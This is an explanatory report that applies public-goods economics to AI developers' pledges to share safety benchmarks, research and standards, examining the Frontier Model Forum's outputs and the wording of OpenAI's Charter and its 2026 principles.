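# What AI developers' pledges to cooperate deliver in shared benchmarks, research and standards

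## Pledges, public goods and the bodies involved

Since 2018, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models have publicly promised to cooperate with other institutions and to supply things that everyone can use, such as safety research, tests and technical standards. These promises are *pledges*, meaning that no law required the companies to make them. Some of the promised work now exists, but it is harder to establish whether outsiders can access it and whether the companies would have produced it anyway.

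The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit that AI developers founded and fund. The FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists advancing the science of AI safety and security as one of its three mandates. The report also presents a product of that work, a test of how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field, but not to the general public.

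Readers who took the companies' pledge of "advancing the science" to mean open science will be disappointed, but those who took it to mean giving knowledge to people able to act on it will not. Restricting access to the questions has an obvious defence, since they deal with research methods that could help make vaccines or weapons. Judging the case requires some vocabulary from economics and a set of questions to ask about every pledge.

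### Rival and excludable goods

Economists sort goods into four types, based on whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others, and *excludable* if it is practical to keep people from using it.

| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common good: fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a subscription television channel | Public good: street lighting |

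*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the same grid to global goods. Its examples of club goods include academic journals and satellite networks, and its examples of public goods include a stable climate and the eradication of a disease.

The virology test is a club good. A second laboratory can run it without using it up, but whoever holds the questions can refuse to share them. The test is excludable mostly because the holders choose to restrict it. They could make it a public good by posting the questions online, but they could not undo the release.

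Something can benefit the public without being a public good. The Frontier Model Forum states on its page *Our mission* that it provides "public benefits", and a club good can do that. If a safety team runs a restricted test, finds a weakness and repairs the model, people who have never heard of the test are safer. Blomquist and colleagues also point out that safety may reach everyone even where the tools that produce it are rival or excludable. Conversely, a free PDF that nobody opens is a public good in the strict sense but doesn't benefit anyone.

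### Evaluation, benchmark, standard, safety framework

These four words turn up in nearly every pledge, and companies use them loosely.

*Evaluation* is the broadest of these terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, uses it for any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impact, before or after release. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models, and anyone who has the tasks can run them again on newer models.

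Many evaluations are not benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 post *Latest from the FMF* described a laboratory study that the organisation was funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Novices would attempt a multi-step biological procedure, one group with help from an AI model and the other with only the internet, and the researchers would compare how often each group succeeded. This is a demanding evaluation, but it yields a finding about one model at one time rather than a tool that others can reuse.

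A *standard* is a written specification or method that several organisations agree to follow. It need not come from an official standards body. For example, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, released version 1.0 of a scale for rating "jailbreaks", which are reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The FMF is taking public comments on it until 21 December 2026. Five member companies supplied approving quotations for the launch, but the scale becomes a standard only when several organisations use it to rate jailbreaks.

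A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy that names levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the developer will apply when a model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the typical form as a set of if-then commitments. A safety framework differs from a standard in that each company writes its own and can rewrite it. The FMF also calls its jailbreak scale a "framework", but "safety framework" here means only a developer's own policy.

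### The organisations

Here, a *developer* is a company that trains general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. The FMF's *Membership* page and annual report list six developers as its members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other developers, including Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, are not members. An agreement among FMF members therefore leaves out companies whose models people use all over the world, so it doesn't represent the whole industry.

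The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) dates from July 2023. It is registered in the United States as a 501(c)(6), the tax category for trade associations, although it says it does no lobbying. Member firms pay for it through fees, and its operating revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, which is small compared with those firms' budgets. The FMF's annual report lists a board of six, one from each member firm, and at least four of them hold posts in policy or public affairs. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy advanced models at scale, have safety reviews that can delay a release, and promise at least three years of financial support.

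MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academics that builds and runs shared benchmarks. Its best-known product, MLPerf, compares the speed of computer systems on AI tasks, and MLCommons has since added safety benchmarks. In the joint statement announcing the FMF, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders named MLCommons among the existing efforts they hoped to support.

Two government institutes, one American and one British, have tested models and published methods. The American institute, a unit of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The newest name matches President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "Artificial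 Intelligence". *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News (2026), reports that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

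The British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, which was called the UK AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It also coordinates the international network of such institutes in 2026. The network has made progress on principles but not yet on putting them into practice. According to the institute's website, there is a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but the field has not settled how.

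Official standards bodies are older and slower. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, and its documents go through drafting committees and votes before publication. ISO shares a committee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of CAISI, writes voluntary guidance that companies often treat as a standard. The FMF comments on NIST's drafts.

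### The main pledges, 2018 to 2026

- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, which promises cooperation with other institutions and the provision of public goods.
- July 2023: Seven companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, make voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration.
- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the FMF and promise a "public library" of evaluations and benchmarks.
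- Late 2023: The four FMF founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund for independent research.
- May 2024: Amazon and Meta join the Frontier Model Forum and commit themselves to its work.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul.
- March 2025: FMF members sign an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.
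- September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which CBS News, in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, reports includes a promise to meet regularly on standards.

### Five questions about delivery

This report devised the five questions below, and a developer could fairly object that it never agreed to them. But a promise to supply something for everyone's use surely implies that the thing will exist and that people will be able to get it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an assessment of countries, similarly considers whether a country's institutions have released safety benchmarks, whether they maintain them, and whether foreign institutions use them. It does not cover why anyone built the benchmark, which a study of pledges must also consider.

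1. **Does the output exist?** Announcements run ahead of work, so this has to come first. It is usually easy to answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, for instance, lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. The count is evidence of activity. It says nothing about whether the documents changed what any company does, and a pledge that passes only this test has passed very little.

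2. **Can outsiders obtain it?** An outsider is someone who neither belongs to the group that made the thing nor works for it. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported the completion of a second biology benchmark, with about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and said that release would follow a review of information hazards, meaning harm that could come from publishing true information. The FMF's annual report, which covers events as late as November 2025, still described the dataset as forthcoming. The caution may be right. Even so, a researcher without access cannot check the prompts or build on them. The answer need not be a plain yes or no, either: access for vetted academics is worth much more than none, and less than a download link.

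3. **Do others use it?** A paper may exist, and be free to all, and sit unread. Evidence of use has to come from somebody other than the maker, such as a rival company that reports a score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives a model's result on the text-only part of the virology test, which shows that a restricted benchmark can still find users. Endorsements are weaker evidence, and weaker still when they come from the companies that paid for the work.

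4. **Is it maintained?** Benchmarks wear out. Their questions leak into the data on which developers train new models, or the models get so good that every score bunches at the top. Written methods age as well, because the systems they describe change within months. Somebody has to keep paying after the launch, when there is less publicity to be had, and a public body is no guarantee of that: CAISSI's published assessments stopped although the centre itself survived.

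5. **Did the pledge cause it?** The part of an output that would not have existed without the pledge is its *additionality*. A widely used tool may pass every other test and still owe nothing to a promise, because a company built it for commercial reasons. Safety work often pays for itself. A developer wants to know how its model fails before its customers do, and when Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum itself gave two reasons for its members' interest in safety: that it is right, and that safer AI is more useful. Philanthropy muddies the picture further. Four developers paid into the AI Safety Fund, which supported the virology test, but so did the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and other donors who had signed no developer's pledge. The test may well have needed the companies' money. To show that it did, one would have to know what its makers would have done without it,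 and a list of publications cannot supply that.

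## Which safety outputs are public goods, and why companies supply too few

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its pledge, but we can make a first guess from whether a safety output is a public good. In economic theory, a company has little reason to pay for a public good, because it cannot charge for it and its rivals can use it just as freely. If a company produces one after pledging to, the pledge may well have mattered. A commercial motive could just as well explain an output that the company can sell or that only fellow members of a club can use.

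### Six outputs and two tests

The table classifies six common outputs by rivalry and excludability. Some have parts that fall into two different categories.

| Output | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the maker shut people out? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper | No | No, if it is free to read | Public good |
| Open benchmark | The files, no; their value as a test, yes | No | Public good at release, closer to a common good as it wears out |
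| Benchmark with hidden questions | Much less | Yes | Club good, though anyone can read published scores |
| Threat information, such as a new jailbreak | Not among defenders | Yes, until it leaks | Club good |
| Technical standard | No; new users usually add to its value | Not once the text is free | Public good |
| Safer model | Access, sometimes; protection of bystanders, no | Access, yes; protection, no | Private or club good for customers, public good for bystanders |

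A published paper is the simplest case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which anyone can use once it is known, from a particular steam engine, which has an owner. Similarly, anyone can read about a safety technique, but applying it may take computing power and skilled staff, which Blomquist and colleagues class as rival and excludable. A free paper may therefore be worth far more to a competing developer than to a university laboratory.

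An open benchmark is harder to classify. One developer can copy the questions without leaving fewer for others, so the files are non-rival. But people want a benchmark for its scores, and use makes the scores less informative. A model whose training data includes the questions and answers may recall an answer instead of working it out. This is *contamination*, and it can happen without anyone intending to cheat. A developer can also tune a model to one particular test, which raises the score without making the model safer.

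The incentives resemble those of a fishery. A developer that trains on the questions gets all the credit for its higher score, while everybody who relied on the benchmark loses a trustworthy measure. An open benchmark is therefore partly rival, even though nobody can use up the files. (*Saturation*, the bunching of scores at the top, is different: better models cause it, and it would happen even if every developer behaved perfectly.)

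A benchmark stays useful longer if its questions are secret, because developers can't train on them. The holder runs the test and publishes only the scores. This makes the benchmark excludable, which turns it from a public good into a club good. Goods often change type in this way. The encyclopedia's example is radio, which anyone with a receiver could hear until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid.

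Keeping test questions secret, however, means outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. It is also hard to keep the questions from a developer that runs the model on its own servers, since each question has to pass through them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, describes an ideal arrangement in which the evaluator cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot tell which tests the evaluator runs, but someone would have to design, build and pay for it.

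Threat information loses much of its value if everyone has it. When one developer discovers a jailbreak and warns another, both can repair their models, and sharing the warning does not use it up. But if attackers read the warning before the models are repaired, it may do more harm than good. Excluding attackers is part of what makes the information useful, so it would be a mistake to promise to share it with everyone.

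A safer model is partly a private good, because the developer can restrict access to paying customers, and partly a public good, because its safety also protects people who don't pay. If a model refuses to produce fake intimate images, the people who would have appeared in them benefit even if they have never heard of the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this case to illustrate a market failure, because the victims suffer psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. Developers have even less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

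A developer may not be able to collect the full value of its safety work, even when all the parties are businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because some of the gains go to others. The firms building the products generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because they are competing with one another. In this model, whether companies underinvest depends on who can charge for the safety gains.

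### Samuelson's condition

The modern theory of public goods begins with the economist Paul Samuelson's *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), which defined them as goods for which one person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". Richard Musgrave added the test of excludability a few years later.

Samuelson restated the idea as a pair of equations in a 1955 paper excerpted in KEI's *Social Goods*. If two people divide X loaves of bread, their shares add up to the total, so X₁ + X₂ = X. If they both enjoy a public good, each has all of it, so X₁ = X and X₂ = X.

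That difference changes how much of the good it makes sense to produce. A buyer of bread should keep buying until the next loaf is worth no more to that buyer than it costs. With a public good, everyone enjoys the next unit, so one has to add up what it is worth to all of them. Samuelson's condition for the best quantity is:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Here MB is the marginal benefit to each person (the value of one more unit), and MC is the marginal cost (the cost of producing that unit).

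Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding a language to a safety test costs $1 million. The first added language is worth $0.4 million to each of six firms, the second $0.2 million and the third $0.1 million, so the totals across the six are $2.4 million, $1.2 million and $0.6 million. Together the firms should pay for the first two languages but not the third, which is worth less than it costs. A firm that considers only its own benefit will not pay for any, because even the first is worth only $0.4 million to it.

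The sum should also include benefits to people outside the industry. If the third language would spare the public $0.5 million of harm, its total value is $1.1 million, and it should be built. But the six firms would stop at two languages even if they cooperated perfectly. An industry body can keep firms from waiting for one another to pay and still supply too little from the public's point of view.

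Charging for tests wouldn't easily fix this. Letting one more laboratory download a test costs almost nothing, so the efficient price is close to zero, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains for goods of this kind. But at a price of zero, the maker can't recover the cost of writing the questions.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds the same pattern in safety research, in that the costs come up front and much of the benefit goes to others. It concludes that exploratory research is probably undersupplied, but says nobody knows how much of the research that society will need is exploratory.

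### Six firms and a $2 million test

The next example also uses invented numbers. A test costs $2 million to build and is worth $0.5 million to each of six firms. Its total value is $3 million, so by Samuelson's reasoning it should be built. But a firm that built it alone would lose $1.5 million, so none will. The table shows what happens when different numbers of firms split the cost equally.

| Firms paying | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each firm that does not pay |
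|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $0.33m | $0.17m | – |
| 5 | $0.40m | $0.10m | $0.50m |
| 4 | $0.50m | $0 | $0.50m |
| 3 | $0.67m | a loss of $0.17m | $0.50m |
| 1 | $2.00m | a loss of $1.50m | $0.50m |

If all six pay, each ends up $0.17 million better off. But a firm that doesn't pay while the other five still build the test gains the full $0.5 million, three times as much. Economists call this *free-riding*, or benefiting without contributing. The other five can threaten to cancel the project, but the threat isn't very convincing because they would still gain $0.1 million each by going ahead. If a second firm refuses to pay, the remaining four gain nothing, and if a third does, those still paying lose money.

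In the usual textbook version, no one supplies the good at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If only Bob pays, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and they have no radio station.

With six firms, defection is profitable only while enough others stay in. An agreement that takes effect only if all six sign could therefore prevent it. Each firm would sign, because it would gain $0.17 million by signing and nothing by refusing. But it is hard to make that condition believable, because five firms that have already signed will be tempted to drop it and carry on without the sixth.

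The example also assumes that each firm knows what the test is worth to the others. In practice, a firm can claim it hardly needs the test and hope the others will pay more of the bill. Governments have the same problem when they try to match taxes to the benefit each citizen gets.

Now suppose one of the six firms values the test at $2.5 million, perhaps because it sells its models to drug companies. It will build the test alone and come out $0.5 million ahead. The other five will each get $0.5 million in value without paying. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called this kind of group "privileged" because at least one member gains enough to pay the whole cost.

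A privileged group needs no pledge, so a test that its keenest firm promised and then built would have no additionality.

The keen firm's test would probably also be smaller than would be best for the group. Suppose an extension costs $0.6 million and is worth $0.4 million to the keen firm and $0.1 million to each of the others, for a total value of $0.9 million. The keen firm would lose $0.2 million by building it, so it has no reason to do so. The firm will also tend to design the test around its own models and customers.

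Olson (2008), in *collective action*, finds that large members contribute a disproportionate share in groups that share a benefit. He calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small" and finds examples in military alliances and international organisations. He also explains why small groups are better than large ones at providing shared benefits. Each of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit from its own contribution, while each of a million gets only a millionth. Two or three large firms can also see what the others do and bargain with them. This is a reason for some optimism about a body like the Frontier Model Forum, which has six members, but also for some wariness, since Olson uses the same argument to explain how a few large firms manage to fix prices.

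Large groups that last usually have what Olson calls *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed its share. Doctors' associations, for instance, give members access to professional publications, referrals and insurance. An AI industry body could similarly offer members restricted tests or early warnings about threats, which would give companies a reason to keep paying their fees.

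However, selective incentives work by excluding people. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) argues that private and group interests are easiest to align for club goods, which are excludable and non-rival. Companies that set out to supply public goods will therefore find it easier to pay for club goods. Even a sincere pledge to provide something "for everyone" is likely to face pressure to exclude some people.

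If every AI firm were required to help pay for safety research, there would be no need to exclude firms that didn't pay from its benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that mandatory insurance might achieve this if the insurer were a mutual, a company owned by its policyholders. Each AI firm would then have to buy into what is in effect a joint venture on safety research. The paper still describes public grants as essential.

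### Sums, weakest links and best shots

So far the contributions have all been added together. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the amount of a public good a community gets need not be the sum of its members' contributions. Suppose five firms each put in 5 units of effort and the sixth puts in 1.

Under *summation*, the community gets the total, which is 26. A shared collection of jailbreak reports works roughly like this, because each new report adds to it.

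Under the *weakest-link* rule, the community gets the minimum, which is 1. Keeping instructions for a biological weapon out of the wrong hands follows this rule. If six models are equally capable and five have strong safeguards, a determined user will go to the sixth.

Under the *best-shot* rule, the community gets the maximum, which is 5. An example would be a mathematical method for proving that an AI system behaves as its designers specified. Once one team has published such a method, nobody needs the second-best attempt.

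Hirshleifer concluded that undersupply tends to be milder for weakest-link goods and worse for best-shot goods. If six firms have equally strong safeguards and one weakens its own, everybody's protection falls by the full amount, so that firm cannot leave the work to the others. With a best-shot good, every firm can. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on people who made their choices in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed the predictions. They also observed that free-riding is generally much less common than traditional theory predicts.

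This offers little reassurance about AI safeguards. A group can maintain a weakest-link good when every member cares about the result. But if a model helps someone attack strangers, most of the harm falls on the strangers, and a developer that expects to lose little may not bother to strengthen its safeguards. The weakest link may also be a company that belongs to no industry body and has made no pledge.

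Hirshleifer thought that disasters bring out unselfish behaviour because survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion about profit-maximising firms. In its model, two firms face a disaster that would end both their profits, and the risk grows if AI capabilities get ahead of safety. Under certain conditions they race anyway, so a common danger may not be enough to make firms cooperate. The model is about the speed of development and takes progress in safety as given, so we can't infer from it whether the same firms would pay for a shared test.

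Theory suggests that voluntary effort will fall furthest short for best-shot goods. Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on a few key technical problems and making sure that the solutions can spread worldwide. A pledge by six companies to each do "more safety research", without a plan for who attempts what, is not well suited to these goods.

### Why a standard is different

Free-riding doesn't describe many standards well. In another example with invented numbers, two firms each have their own scale for rating jailbreaks. If both adopt firm A's scale, A gains 3 and B gains 2. If both adopt firm B's scale, A gains 2 and B gains 3. If each keeps its own, neither gains anything, because nobody can compare their ratings.

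Once both firms use A's scale, B would lose 2 by abandoning it, so B follows the standard without anyone enforcing it. The firms disagree earlier, when they are choosing the standard. Each would prefer its own scale, which its staff already know and its systems already use.

Game theorists call this a *coordination* problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free-riding gives the example of founding a state. People can cheat on their taxes once a state exists, but nobody can free-ride on its existence, because it exists either for everyone or for no one. De Neufville likewise distinguishes coordination problems, in which individual and collective interests mostly agree, from competitive ones, such as a race to build a technology.

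Drafting a standard costs money, and every company would be glad to let another do it. But the company that drafts it also gains much influence over its content, which gives it a private reason to volunteer. Standards should therefore be less scarce than open benchmarks. The more likely problem is that they will favor the companies that wrote them.

This argument applies best to standards that help people compare or exchange things, which will largely enforce themselves. Documents that require six months of costly testing before each release are also called standards, but they will not enforce themselves, because a firm that quietly skips the tests saves the money and still benefits if its rivals' care makes customers trust AI.

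### Safety as a global public good

Several groups have described AI safety as a whole as a public good. The fullest treatment is a March 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues, whose two lead authors were based at Oxford. They argue that markets may supply too little safety because the company that provides it bears the costs while everyone benefits. Countries are also tempted to underinvest, because each can hope to gain from its competitors' caution while spending its own resources on getting ahead.

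International statements have applied the label "public good" to quite different things, including technical safety measures, scientific knowledge about AI and the ability to govern it. The authors do not choose among these uses, and they recommend further research rather than particular policies.

Blomquist and colleagues' most important reservation is that safety work can advance capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Better methods for seeing how a model works internally may help people supervise it, but may also help them build a more powerful and riskier one. Some safety measures also become possible only with more advanced AI. The researchers call this the "safety-capability paradox". It also makes "safety-washing" possible, in which a company describes an advance in capabilities as progress on safety.

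They think that some work can clearly be separated from capabilities, such as tools for detecting harmful content, procedures for responding to incidents, and protocols for testing safety properties. Other work is closely tied to capabilities, including research on making advanced models do what people intend, and improvements in reliability. Evaluation includes both kinds of work, because some tests depend on sophisticated AI reasoning.

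A company has commercial reasons to fund safety research that also improves its products, but it also has reasons to keep the results to itself. Research that improves only safety is easier to share, but the company has less reason to fund it. A pledge would be most valuable if it led companies to fund research that improves only safety, and a company's total spending on "safety" doesn't show whether this has happened.

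The other reservation is that if safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that control the most advanced systems may be held less accountable for it. Blomquist and colleagues regard this as a real risk of the public-good framing. They add that companies may invest less if the world expects them to share their advances while still bearing the cost. Both worries seem sound, but the first is a reason to put more pressure on the leading developers, and the second is a reason to find some way of paying them. A developer's duty to make its own model safe does not depend on what anyone else contributes, and the public-good framing fits common tools much better than it fits that duty.

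*The Singapore Consensus*, published two months later, takes a more practical approach. It focuses on "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would share widely out of self-interest. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards. The candidates in AI include some verification methods, risk management standards, risk evaluations, and carefully defined thresholds for when a risk demands action.

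The document also says that a company or country that finds a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse may want to warn others so that they can prepare. But it says that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share widely. So some of the things that competitors have reason to share should go only to a few recipients.

The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, acting in a personal capacity. Their involvement makes the list a more credible guide to what technical people at rival firms think they could share, but it doesn't commit their employers to anything. The document argues that nobody benefits when AI incidents occur. That explains why every developer would like the research to exist, but not why any particular developer would pay for it, which is the problem Olson identified.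 Aviation addresses much of this problem through compulsory certification of aircraft, but a voluntary pledge has no equivalent.

### What companies get out of contributing

Companies do contribute, and they have private reasons to. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that the leading developers make public declarations about safety and are also private companies trying to beat their competitors and gain market share. Four motives seem especially likely, and each would lead to a different kind of output. These predictions are inferences from the companies' incentives, and a single project may well serve more than one motive.

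A company that wants a good reputation needs people to notice what it does, so it will favour work it can announce, such as a large fund or a new benchmark with its name on it. It has less reason to correct errors in the benchmark two years later, and very little reason to publish a test on which its own model does badly. If reputation is the main motive, we would expect companies to launch many projects but do little to maintain them.

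*Recruitment* gives companies a reason to publish papers, because researchers often want to publish under their own names and a company that lets them will find it easier to hire them. It also favors openness, since a paper that outsiders can't read does little for a researcher's career. But the papers will cover what interests researchers, so routine work, such as cleaning a dataset or keeping an old test running, will tend to go undone.

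A company that seeks influence over rules will put its effort into standards and model policies, and will want to finish them before a government decides. The drafts are likely to resemble the company's existing practices. They will probably be free to download, but that is weak evidence of generosity, because a draft can't influence regulators who can't read it.

*Cheaper testing* is perhaps the most dependable of the four motives. If six firms all need to know whether their models could help somebody make a pathogen, they can save money by building one test together. This motive favours restricted benchmarks and pooled information about threats, which firms can share with each other without making them public. It also gives firms a reason to maintain a test after the publicity has faded, because they are using it themselves. The only reason it gives them to let outside researchers in is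 that they might find a fault the firms had missed.

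## How developers word their pledges to cooperate

Most pledges to cooperate are a sentence or two long, and small choices in wording determine whether anyone can later show that a company broke them. Outsiders can check whether a company published two safety tests by June as promised, but they have almost nothing to check if it said only that it expects sharing to become more important.

The table breaks six pledges into the same seven parts: who promises, which verb they use, what they will produce, for whom, by when, what evidence they will offer, and how they can get out of the pledge. It also includes OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, which is not strictly a pledge because OpenAI got something in return. A dash means the text doesn't address that part.

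| Text | Who | Verb | Output | For whom | By when | Evidence | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, April 2018 | OpenAI | Will cooperate; is committed to providing | "Public goods", undefined | Society | – | – | Safety and security concerns |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies | Commit to set up or join | A forum for shared standards and information | Companies and governments | – | – | Lapse once regulation covers the same issues |
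| FMF founding statement, July 2023 | Four companies | Will focus on | A public library of tests; best practices; channels for sharing information | The public, in the case of the library | The coming year | – | A focus need not end in a product |
| California memorandum, October 2025 | OpenAI | Will publish; will provide | The Charter; progress reports | The public | Reports at least yearly | The documents themselves | Both parties must agree in writing to end it |
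| *Our principles*, April 2026 | OpenAI | Will work with | Solutions to new risks | Society | – | – | Positions may change |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Agree to meet | Standards and best practices | The companies' own systems | Regular meetings, no date for a standard | None for the standards | Voluntary, no penalties |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments, nine companies | Agree to publish | Evaluation findings; a shared repository | The public | – | The repository itself | Covers only "non-sensitive" findings |

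The columns for dates and evidence are the emptiest, and they are the ones that somebody checking a pledge needs most.

### OpenAI's Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit research company. That same month Jack Clark, then its strategy and communications director, presented the Charter to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) states that the Charter "governs how we as an organization approach our mission and the broader community", though "governs" is a strong verb for a text that contains no means of enforcement.

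OpenAI's mission, according to its Charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The three statements most relevant to cooperation appear under the heading "Cooperative orientation".

In the opening statement, OpenAI promises to "actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions". One joint paper with one university would satisfy this. To show that OpenAI had broken the promise, an outsider would have to show that it cooperated with nobody, which is hard to imagine of an AI company of any size. The promise covers rival companies only if they count as research institutions.

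OpenAI's Charter also commits the company to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". The Charter doesn't define a public good, but its one example, published research, fits the economist's definition well. OpenAI says that "today" its public goods include publishing most of its AI research. Outsiders can count the papers OpenAI releases, but they can't check whether these represent more than half of its research, because only OpenAI knows how much it leaves unpublished. The word "today" also limits the statement to 2018.

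The last statement is a forecast. OpenAI expects safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, "while increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". It predicts that sharing such research will become more important, but doesn't promise to share more of it in exchange for publishing less ordinary research, as readers often assume. The forecast could be correct even if OpenAI shared less safety research every year.

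The verb also changes from "publishing" to "sharing", and a company can share a finding without publishing it, for example by showing it only to a closed group of five other companies.

OpenAI deserves some credit for warning in 2018 that it would publish less, and nobody can fairly accuse it of having promised permanent openness. It gave only safety and security as reasons. Withholding a paper to protect a commercial lead would not fit either reason, but outsiders can't tell why a paper was withheld.

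Two promises elsewhere in the Charter are firmer. OpenAI commits itself to driving "the broad adoption" of safety research across the AI community, and outsiders can see evidence of adoption, such as a rival's technical report that describes using the method. In the stop-and-assist commitment, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. This is the document's most exact promise of cooperation, with a specific action and a suggested trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualify, and it describes the trigger only as a typical one.

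Outsiders can check whether OpenAI cooperates with anyone, whether it has released any safety work that others can use, and roughly whether its ordinary publishing has shrunk. They can't tell whether it has provided enough such work, what share of its research it publishes, or whether security was the true reason it held something back.

Clark was much more specific when he asked others to pay. In his testimony he listed measurements the field lacked, including standardised environments for testing robots, and urged the government to run more competitions and consider making one agency the main measurer of AI. Any of these would have fit well in a list of public goods that OpenAI intended to supply.

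### The principles of April 2026

Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five principles that guide the company: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to cooperate comes under resilience, where Altman writes that AI will bring new risks and that OpenAI "will work with other companies, ecosystems, governments, and society to solve them".

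This pledge is wider than the Charter in one respect, because it names other companies. It also names a source of money: OpenAI will make "significant use" of the resources of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, puts the value of the non-profit's stake in the company at close to $200 billion. The promise could be worth a great deal or very little, because OpenAI gives no figure for "significant" and the stake is in shares, not cash. A tenth of one per cent of the stake would be about $200 million, more than sixty times the Frontier Model Forum's yearly revenue.

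The public-goods sentence and the forecast about publishing are both gone, leaving no general commitment to supply public goods and no mention of publishing research. Altman's examples of shared work are defences against new pathogens and the use of AI models to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Some of this would be a public good in the strict sense, since a repair to open-source software protects everyone who runs it.

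OpenAI's 2018 stop-and-assist pledge committed it to stop competing under certain conditions. The 2026 text is weaker, stating only an expectation. Altman expects periods when OpenAI may need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

Under adaptability, Altman writes that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns, and he promises transparency about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". This is one of the few promises in the text that readers can test immediately, and the text itself falls short because it doesn't mention the Charter or give a reason for leaving out the public-goods commitment.

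However, omitting the sentence from the new principles does not withdraw it from the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. News coverage nevertheless treated the principles as a rewrite. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), for example, describes a shift from long-term risk towards social and economic questions, and notes that critics may see a response to political pressure. OpenAI's own usage supports that reading. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) says that its work is guided by five core principles, which are the five Altman set out.

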